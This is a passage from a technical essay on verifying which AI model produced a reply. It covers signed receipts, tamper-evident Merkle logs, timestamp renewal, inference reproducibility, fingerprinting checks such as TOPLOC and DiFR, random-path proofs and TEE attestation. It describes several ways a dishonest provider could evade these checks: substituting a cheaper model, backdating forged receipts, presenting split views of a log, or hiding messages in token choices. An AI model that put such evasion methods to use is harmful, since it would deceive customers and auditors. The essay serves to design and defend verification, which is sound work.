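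A stolen key is the hardest failure to notice, because the thief's receipts are indistinguishable from real ones. En Nakhai has each signer number its receipts and include a hash of the previous receipt in each new one. If two receipts have the same number but different predecessors, either the signer has misbehaved or somebody else has the key. The rule as written would miss a thief who forges a single receipt directly after the latest genuine one, since the forged receipt and the signer's next one would have the same predecessor. The rule also works only if someone collects and compares receipts from many customers.

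A provider has to cancel a stolen signing key. Flores distinguishes between retiring a key, which leaves older receipts valid, and declaring it compromised, which invalidates every receipt signed with it. The stricter rule is necessary because a thief can backdate forgeries. But it also lets a dishonest provider disown an embarrassing receipt by claiming that someone stole the key, and outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true. Flores advises customers to check each receipt when it arrives and keep the result, along with a copy of that day's register. A public log that nobody can secretly rewrite would let others confirm which keys were valid at the time.

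## Logs that show tampering

A log can prove that a receipt existed by a certain date only if nobody can later change the log undetected. An ordinary server log doesn't meet this condition because it is a file on the provider's own machine. An administrator can open it, replace the name of a cheap model with that of an expensive one, and save it without leaving any trace in the file.

### Chaining the records

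The hash chain that protects streamed replies also works for a log, with one link per entry. In a log of 1,000 entries, changing entry 400 alters its hash and the 600 after it.

That doesn't stop the provider, who can recompute all 601 hashes in about a millisecond and present the new chain as the original. The chain becomes useful once someone outside the company keeps a copy of a later hash. If a customer recorded the thousandth hash on Monday, the provider can't produce a different history on Friday that ends in the same value.

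Checking a long hash chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that an early entry in a log of a billion entries leads to the latest hash, the customer needs the hash of every later entry, which can mean downloading 32 gigabytes.

### A tree over eight receipts

A Merkle tree cuts this to less than a kilobyte. The version here follows IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force for logging website certificates. It has two rules:

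leaf = HASH(0 ‖ entry)

parent = HASH(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

In a toy version, each receipt's hash is a two-digit number. Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

| Receipts covered | Hashes |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 12, 47, 30, 85, 61, 35, 73, 44 |
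| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 83, 75, 18, 63 |
| 1–4, 5–8 | 24, 17 |
| 1–8 (the root) | 89 |

The log's keeper signs the root, 89, and publishes it. A customer who holds receipt 6 can now ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the receipt is in the tree. The customer hashes the receipt and gets 35. The keeper sends three hashes: 61 (receipt 5), 63 (receipts 7–8) and 24 (receipts 1–4). The customer works up the tree:

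- Receipts 5–6: 3 × 61 + 35 = 218, keep 18
- Receipts 5–8: 3 × 18 + 63 = 117, keep 17
- Root: 3 × 24 + 17 = 89

The result matches the published root. If the keeper had put a different receipt, with hash 36, in sixth place, the tree's root would be 92, and the customer's receipt would not lead to it.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had only six receipts. That tree combined receipts 1–4 with receipts 5–6, so its root was 3 × 24 + 18 = 90. The keeper now sends 24, 18 and 63, the value for receipts 7–8. The customer recomputes the old root, 90, from the first two numbers. The customer then combines 18 and 63 to get 17 for receipts 5–8, and combines 24 with 17 to get the new root, 89.

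Suppose the keeper had altered receipt 2 in the meantime, changing its hash from 47 to 48. Receipts 1–4 would then hash to 27, and the new root would be 98. The keeper would have to send a single value for receipts 1–4, but the old root requires 24 and the new one requires 27. With real hashes, nobody knows a feasible way to find a value that works for both roots.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size contains at most 31 hashes, according to the formula in the IETF standard.

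### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest provider could keep two logs, one to show a customer and one to show an auditor. Entry 6 in the first log is the receipt the customer holds, but entry 6 in the second lists a different model. Each log is a properly built tree with its own signed root, so every proof passes. The customer and the auditor can detect this split-view attack only by comparing roots.

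Customers and auditors seldom check that a log's history is unchanged, so log operators recruit witnesses, independent organisations that countersign the log's root hashes. Each witness remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. This takes about a kilobyte of data per root, and the witness never sees a receipt.

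Suppose the customer's program requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. Two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures in total, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. If the program requires three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. If it requires four, the keeper needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

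### The precedent of website certificates

Website security has relied on logs of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks the site's certificate. The certificate is a statement by a company called a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to the site. A careless or hacked authority can certify an impostor's key, so authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

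In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued a pre-certificate, which the IETF standard treats as a binding commitment to issue a certificate. The log didn't prevent Thawte's mistake, but Google might never have discovered it otherwise. Further investigation found many more improper Symantec certificates, and in 2018 the main browsers stopped trusting the company's certificates.

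The operators of these logs are also accountable. An operator that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it to the log within a fixed time. After that time, anyone who has seen the promise can request an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. Failure to supply one is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

Certificate authorities had to log their certificates because browsers began to refuse unlogged ones. No widely used program refuses unlogged AI receipts. Website owners can also recognise false entries in a certificate log because they know which certificates they ordered. An entry stating that a certain model wrote a certain reply looks the same whether or not it is true, so people watching the log couldn't tell which entries were false.

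### Logs that could carry AI receipts

The IETF now has a general standard for logs of signed statements, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A supplier signs a statement about a product, a log service registers it and returns proof of registration, and the buyer checks both the statement and the proof. The statement could be a model's manifest or a receipt for one reply. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes the common interface that different companies' software would use, and was still a draft in May.

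Sigstore, the signing service, already runs Rekor, a public log for software signatures. Rekor would be better suited to manifests, which a developer signs once per release, than to billions of receipts.

Timestamping is simpler and needs no log. Under RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, a customer sends the hash of a document to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns them without ever seeing the document. The authority could backdate a timestamp, but the keeper of a witnessed log can't add an entry to the part of the log covered by a root that the witnesses have already signed.

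Storing the hashes costs little. A provider that answers a billion requests a day would produce about two billion hashes for each day's tree, or 64 gigabytes. A year of them comes to about 23 terabytes, which would cost around $470 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Staff and reliable servers would cost far more. The provider can also build its own tree each hour and register only the root in a public log, which makes 8,760 entries a year instead of one for every receipt. Each customer then needs two inclusion proofs, one from the receipt to the hourly root and one from that root to the public log.

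*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that already keeps inference records in a public data store, EigenDA. Whoever runs a model on the service encrypts each request and reply and posts them there with a signed receipt, and EigenDA supplies inclusion proofs. For a fixed period anyone can challenge the result, and a committee then decrypts the record and runs the model again. The committee can do this only while the record is available. An inclusion proof doesn't stop the store's operators from withholding the data, so the design relies on several operators holding copies.

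Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a tamper-evident log for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. The agency would log a hash of each file as it arrives and another of the cleaned-up text that the model receives. On appeal, an independent board could check whether the agency had altered an application before scoring it. The agency would need to log the hashes before scoring, because a hash recorded afterward could belong to any version of the file.

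### False entries and missing ones

A log, like a signature, doesn't show that a receipt is true. If the provider signs a false receipt, the log only stops the provider from changing its account later.

The log alone also doesn't show whether the provider left something out, but customers can find out using their receipts signed by the provider. If a customer asks for an inclusion proof and the provider can't supply one after the promised delay, the signed receipt is evidence of the omission. A fairly small number of checks will catch a provider that omits receipts at random. If it leaves out 1% and customers check 500 receipts chosen at random, the probability that all 500 are in the log is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a provider could omit only the receipts of customers who never check, so the customer's software should check automatically.

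Such checks don't help an auditor find replies that the provider issued no receipt for. To find them, an auditor could compare the number of log entries with the number of requests the provider billed, though that requires access to the bills. Numbered receipts also show when a customer has left one out. An application builder that submits receipts 1 to 40 and 42 to 50 in a dispute will have to explain why number 41 is missing.

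### Private data in a permanent record

Under the European Union's data protection law, people can in many cases require a company to delete their personal data, which is difficult if the data are in a log that nobody can alter. Storing only hashes in the log helps, but if each is a hash of the text alone, anyone can still test a guess, such as "Am I pregnant?", by hashing it and comparing the results.

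As in the sealed-envelope example, the provider can prevent this by hashing each receipt together with a random number, called a salt. It records only the hash in the log and gives the salt to the customer. To erase the record later, the provider deletes the text, the receipt and the salt. The hash stays in the log, so the tree still works, but without the salt nobody can test a guess against it.

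Salting doesn't remove the conflict entirely. Lawyers can still argue about whether the remaining hash is personal data, and the time of each entry remains visible. Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the provider has deleted its copies, only a customer who kept both the receipt and the salt can show what the entry was. A provider expecting a dispute may therefore welcome a reason to delete.

Publishing encrypted conversations, as EigenAI does, carries more risk. Anyone can download them and keep the copies until the encryption can be broken, and a deletion request won't remove those copies.

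### When signatures weaken

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

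The best public clue to what is affected is an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. Its list of algorithms to look for covers 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. AEX signs receipts with Ed25519, which uses one of them.

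This is only an inference. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) cites a former NSA official who thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. But Soghoian also says that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that another of these curves, P-256, was broken, at least in the sense cryptographers use the word. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

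If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough resources may be able to work out a provider's private key from its public one, and then backdate forgeries as a key thief could. A genuine receipt from 2026 would still be good evidence if its owner could prove it existed before anyone could forge it, and a log entry or timestamp from 2026 can prove that. The Merkle tree should remain secure, because it depends on a hash function, and the algorithms on the NSA's list are for signatures and key exchange. But the signatures on the tree's root may be no stronger than the one on the receipt.

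Whoever keeps the evidence must therefore renew its timestamp before the old one weakens, by hashing the receipt and the old timestamp together and getting a new timestamp with a stronger signature. Suppose a receipt from October 2026 has an RSA timestamp from the same month, a post-quantum timestamp from January 2027 and a 2040 timestamp that uses a newer scheme. A court in 2045 would check the 2040 timestamp first. If its signature is still sound, it proves that the 2027 timestamp already existed in 2040, when nobody could forge one. In the same way, the 2027 timestamp proves that the RSA timestamp is genuine, and the RSA timestamp proves that the receipt existed in October 2026. A single renewal can protect a whole log, since it has to cover only the root. If the hash function weakens, the keeper must still have the original receipts to hash them again with a new one.

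Renewing a timestamp after the cryptography has been broken is too late. Receipts from the autumn of 2026 are already slightly open to doubt, because the two companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" and point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Forging a chat receipt is an unlikely first use of the attack, since few organisations may be able to afford it, on Valsorda's reading. Still, a timestamp takes seconds to get, and waiting makes the doubt harder to dismiss. A root does not always need a signature. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times*, where anyone with an old copy can look them up.

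For new signatures, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme standardised by the US standards agency NIST, with RSA at 3,072 bits or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so a half-kilobyte receipt would grow to about three kilobytes. The provider can reduce this by using a tree and signing one root for a million receipts. Each receipt then needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus a signature that the whole batch shares, but customers have to wait for the batch to close. Customers' programs must stop accepting new receipts signed only with the old scheme, or a forger will keep using it.

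ML-DSA may not stay secure forever either. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind it, though not enough for a practical attack. The company is now "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). NIST remains confident, according to *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

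A log's keeper can sign each root with two schemes built on different mathematics if the evidence has to last decades, so that a forger would have to break both. One could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, which is a lot to attach to every receipt but hardly matters for a root signed once an hour.

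## Repeating or spot-checking a run

The most direct way to check whether a logged receipt is true is to rerun the request on the model it names and compare the outputs.

### What the checker needs

The checker needs the weights, and can hash them to confirm they match the manifest. It also needs every token the model received, including the hidden prompt, earlier turns and the results of any tools. A log of hashes can confirm that a copy of this text is genuine, but someone must have kept the copy. If the model picked its tokens partly at random, the checker also needs the seed.

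Reproducing a reply exactly may also depend on the software and hardware used. Requests to EigenAI specify the software package, the type of GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large models) and its driver version. Alves and colleagues treat all three as fixed when a run is repeated.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it one token at a time, because the checker already has the whole reply. It can feed in the prompt and reply together and get the model's scores for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times in practice, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

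### Why honest repeats differ

A checker who repeats an honest run will often get a different reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely token.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

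A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts together, and the way it splits them can change the result. The effect is deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result. But a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits its sums. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The documentation of SGLang, a program for serving models, names varying batch sizes as the main cause of differing outputs.

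In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They also explain that the fast single-pass check itself introduces differences, because a model groups its sums differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and then writes 50.

The type of chip can also affect the result. An ordinary processor may add a list of numbers from one end to the other, while a GPU may split the same list across thousands of lanes. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit, therefore distinguishes determinism (getting the same result every time on one machine) from bitwise reproducibility (getting it on different hardware as well). When Alves and colleagues compared two generations of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H100, the models'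 scores differed by only about one part in ten million, but no pair of results matched exactly.

Such tiny differences usually have no effect on the text. But when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the reply.

### Making the results match

Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. This removes the largest source of differences between runs, but it rules out many of the optimizations that make GPUs fast.

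In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels took 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a reproducible answer also slowed other customers' requests in the same batch, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

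The slowdowns are larger in the most recent measurements. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four H100 GPUs and measured the time per output token. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard settings, depending on the load. The equivalent mode of vLLM, another serving program, took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

Faster methods appeared in the second half of 2026. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server chooses a different kernel for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the choices in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead, which added 5.4% to 6.9% overhead in tests on two smaller models, and *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to similar effect. Detent's results are reproducible only while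 its settings stay the same, so the manifest would have to include those settings and the checker would have to use them.

These methods don't make different chips produce identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that do so across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for the linear layers, which do the large matrix multiplications. Getting identical results on chips from different manufacturers remains an open problem.

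A provider can also keep its existing kernels and record the batch and setup used for each run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker with this information can reproduce the results of ordinary inference engines, provided that the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, so the checker doesn't need the same hardware. This could help in a dispute several years after the reply, when the original chips may be hard to rent.

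### Penalties for an inexact match

EigenAI requires anyone who runs a model on the service to put up a deposit. When somebody challenges a result, the system picks a committee to run the model again, and members with larger deposits are more likely to be chosen. Each member reruns the model inside a trusted execution environment and votes on whether the output is the same, byte for byte. The result stands if at least two thirds vote yes. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the output that most of the committee obtained replaces the disputed one.

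Alves and colleagues tested whether honest runs match. They ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, for 10,000 runs in all, and every hash matched. Their kernels ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard mathematics library. That figure covers only the kernels, so it isn't comparable with the slowdowns for whole services above.

Under exact matching, an honest operator with a faulty memory chip could lose its deposit, just as a cheating one would. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, which they dealt with by turning on error correction.

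The vote also depends on an honest committee, and Alves and colleagues assume that members holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest. One honest repeat is enough to discover a false result, as they say, but not to win the vote. If that assumption fails, a dishonest group with just over a third of the votes can take an honest operator's deposit by voting no.

### Fingerprints that survive rounding

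Instead of requiring an exact match, a verifier can accept small differences and reject large ones. This works only if the differences between honest runs are much smaller than those caused by cheating. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured both kinds of difference on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of three tokens and added up the differences in all its scores. Changing the batch size produced a total difference of at most 10.91. Among changes to the model, a single extra step of training produced the smallest difference, 471, while 8-bit quantisation produced at least 3,499.

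That gap is wide, but to let a customer use it, a provider would have to send a lot of data, since a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC in January 2025 to need far less data. It uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its scores. Rounding disturbs small activations more than large ones, so TOPLOC records only the largest activations from the model's last layer.

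The provider stores the model's largest activations as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the two largest are 7 in position 3 and 11 in position 5. The formula 1 + 2*x* gives 7 when *x* is 3 and 11 when *x* is 5, so the provider sends just the coefficients, 1 and 2. The checker runs the model over the same text and finds its own largest activations. If they are also in positions 3 and 5, it puts those positions into the formula and gets 7 and 11, which should be close to its own values. A different model would probably have its largest activations elsewhere, where the formula gives unrelated numbers.

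TOPLOC uses 128 activations and takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of activations. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of GPU. But Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC misses smaller changes, such as quantisation, because it uses a single fixed threshold.

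A fingerprint of this kind also shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the reply with a cheap model, run the advertised model over the finished text once, and send a genuine fingerprint. This could save money, because Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing existing text is three to five times faster than generating it. They nevertheless argue that the provider would save nothing, since it still has to run the advertised model.

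### Checking the tokens themselves

DiFR, from November 2025, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so a checker who knows the seed can work out the same totals. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
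|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| no | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| perhaps | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The checker expects "no". If the provider sent "yes", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. The gap for "perhaps" is 2.7, which is much harder to explain that way. DiFR caps very large gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

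When provider and checker are both honest, more than 98% of their tokens match. With a quantised model, often more than 95% still match, so most tokens give no evidence of cheating and the checker needs many of them. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each configuration.

| Deviation | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
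| Weights stored with 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results from earlier tokens | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature (the amount of randomness) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, if the hardware matches |

For the 4-bit weights, the AUC was above 0.999, where 1 means the test separates honest from dishonest output perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The weakest result was for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When honest runs could come from different GPUs, the extra noise hid the change in temperature.

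A single reply of ordinary length can therefore expose a crude substitution. To catch subtler ones, the checker has to pool many replies, and the result applies only to the pool as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues recommend pools of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which would suit a customer who suspects a host of routine substitution but not a dispute about one short answer.

Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B with different software, Hugging Face's, it drifted from the reference about as far as the version with 8-bit storage did. They chose to exclude those runs from the main baseline. A provider using that software could reasonably object if the manifest hadn't set the tolerance in advance.

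Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, though a shared seed leaves less. Cankaya warns that a provider could hide messages in the choice between acceptable tokens, or slip unreported work into a batch. A simpler test measures the probability the model assigns to the reply's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues passed it with a quantised model by adjusting the temperature until the averages matched, but the same method failed against DiFR.

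Customers of open-model hosts can already use a limited form of DiFR. If they request temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so they don't need a seed. But a dishonest host could serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures, so checking normal traffic requires a seed that the customer can set and a published sampling procedure.

Karvonen and colleagues also offer a version that compares compressed activations. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check where the text came from.

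### Opening random parts of a run

All these checks require somebody to run the model again. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that takes far less work. The customer needs a commitment to the weights, published by somebody trustworthy, but not the weights themselves.

The provider runs the model and records every activation. It puts the record into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the customer with the reply. After that it can't change the record. The customer then sends a random number, which selects one value in the model's output, and the provider opens that value, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The customer checks that

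*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

where *a*ⱼ is the selected value, each *a*ᵢ is an activation feeding into it, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and φ is a fixed function that is part of the model's design. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the value should be 4. The random number then selects one of the inputs, and the customer checks it in the same way, continuing back layer by layer until the path reaches the prompt.

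Anchuri and colleagues timed this on Llama-2-7B and compared it with zkLLM, a system that proves every step of the computation:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Customer's time to check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster, but the guarantee is much weaker. Full soundness would mean that a provider has only a tiny chance of getting a wrong output accepted, even by forging the record. Anchuri and colleagues don't claim full soundness for language models. They instead assume trace separation, which means that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their activations must also differ in many places, so a random path will probably include a difference. This covers a provider that runs a cheaper model and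 commits to an honest record of that run.

The evidence for the assumption is reasonable but limited. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 short sequences, and every path they tried showed a difference greater than 0.01. They also tried to forge records for false outputs. In one attack, none of about 3.5 million paths came within 0.37 of passing. In another, which swapped the model's most and least likely tokens, the closest path came within 0.031.

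The safety of those margins depends on how much rounding error the customer accepts. Against a small test network, forgeries passed 11.7% of the time with a tolerance of 0.01 and 73.3% with a tolerance of 0.1. Anchuri and colleagues suggest 0.0001, but the 16-bit numbers in their Llama tests are about 0.001 apart for values just above 1, so a real service would probably need a looser tolerance.

A forger who can limit the changes to very few values is much harder to catch. If only one value in a layer of *N* is wrong, a random path has a 1/*N* chance of passing through it. Llama-2-7B's main layers are 4,096 values wide, so the chance is about 0.02%. Checking 1,000 independent paths would raise it to only 22%, and the proofs could take up several gigabytes.

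Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, also have the provider commit to its activations, but the customer chooses which layers to open based on how much they affect the output. On LLaMA2 this added 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% to the customer's. The commitments are cryptographically secure, but the check catches a wrong output only with some probability, which depends on which layers the customer picks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses zero-knowledge proofs for the sampled parts, notes that a committed record can contain invalid computation anywhere outside the region checked.

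### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Random checks are unnecessary if two parties have both run the model and got different answers, because a referee can use a method called bisection to find the exact point where their runs first differ.

Suppose Alice and Bob run the same eight-step computation on the same input, but Alice gets 40 and Bob gets 42. Each has already committed to a full record of the run, so neither can change it during the dispute. A referee asks what they had after step 4, and both say 17. The disagreement must have started later, so the referee asks about step 6. Alice says 25 and Bob says 27. The referee then asks about step 5, and both say 21. The referee carries out step 6 starting from 21 and finds out who is right.

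This took three questions, and a computation with a billion steps would take about 30. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each entry in the record also includes a hash of everything before it, because otherwise Alice and Bob might have the same value after step 4 despite disagreeing about step 2. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the correct claim always wins if at least one party is honest. If both are lying, the referee learns only which of them was wrong at the step where they first differed.

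*Verde* (2025) applies bisection to training. The referee finds the training step where two parties diverged, then the first operation in that step where their results differ. Recomputing only that operation instead of the whole step reduces the referee's computation and communication by a factor of about 100.

Rounding would make two honest parties with different GPUs disagree almost from the start, leaving the referee to judge a harmless difference in the last digit. The procedure therefore needs either kernels that give identical results or a referee who ignores small differences. *TAO* (2025) takes the second approach and sets a tolerance for each type of operation. When the search has narrowed to one operation, the referee checks whether the error is within a limit derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If that limit is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes,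 using error sizes measured in honest runs.

### Closed weights

Most of these methods are of little use to a customer of a closed model. Song points out that such a customer can't repeat the run because they never have the weights, the full context and the seed. Bisection fails for the same reason, since it needs a second party who has run the model.

That leaves the provider and any auditor it chooses to trust. The provider can learn a lot by repeating its own runs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Regular repeats might have caught it sooner. But a customer who distrusts the provider has no reason to accept its internal checks.

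An auditor would need access to the weights, the hidden prompts, and the customer's conversation. Providers guard their weights closely, so the auditor might have to work on the provider's machines. The auditor would then need to confirm that those machines had loaded the committed model.

A customer could check random paths without having the weights, but each proof reveals some of them. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the opened values are correct without revealing them. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole run, but they haven't built it.

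## Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can automatically supply evidence of what software a provider's machine is running. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine, and it can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. A customer can check the attestation without a copy of the weights or an auditor's visit to the provider's site.

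Cloud servers usually run programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read and change everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments (TEEs) that encrypt a virtual machine's memory and prevent the hypervisor from reading or changing it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic. Companies mostly buy this technology to keep data secret, but for proving which model wrote a reply, it matters more that the operator can't replace the software after the TEE has attested to it.

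### From the factory to the signed reply

The manufacturer puts a secret into each processor, and the processor derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer then issues certificates that link this key to its own root key (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Without those certificates, a host could write a program that imitates a TEE and sign the program's reports with a key the host generated itself.

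Next comes measured boot. Before the machine runs each piece of software, it hashes that piece and adds the result to a running measurement:

new measurement = HASH(old measurement ‖ HASH(next piece))

Software can add to the measurement but can't reset it without a restart, so a malicious program can't erase the record that it was loaded. If the machine skips the measurement, the customer learns only that the chip is genuine, not what it is running.

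The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the chip's firmware (built-in software) version, a flag for debug mode and a short field that the program inside the TEE can fill with any data.

None of this covers the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about generative models, treats the GPU as untrusted until the virtual machine has obtained an attestation from it. In the exchange that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that nonce, along with certificates showing that NVIDIA made the chip and that it is in confidential mode. If the software omits this check, the host can attach its own device and make it return arbitrary results.

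The model's weights are the easiest part to leave out of an attestation. They can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a server normally reads them from a disk after it has booted, and the measurement covers only the serving program. Suppose a host builds an image containing vLLM and a setting that loads whatever model is on the attached disk. The host could then replace a model with 400 billion parameters with one that has 8 billion, and the measurement would stay the same. The signatures would still verify, and a customer who checked everything in the attestation report would not know which model was running.

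To close this gap, the measured program has to hash the weights itself, compare the result with the provider's commitment, and refuse to start if they differ. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The program should hash the copy in protected memory, because the host could otherwise supply the right file for the check and a different one for loading. The expected hash must be part of the measured software or settings, or the host can change it. The program also has to reject any weights or adapter that arrive later unless it checks them too. The same requirements apply to the prompt template, the hidden prompt and the rest of the manifest.

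Finally, the TEE has to sign the replies. After booting, the program generates a key pair whose private half never leaves the TEE, and puts a hash of the public half, *K*, into the free field of the report:

report = Sign(chip's key; measurement, firmware version, HASH(*K* ‖ nonce))

receipt = Sign(private half of *K*; request hash, reply hash, manifest hash)

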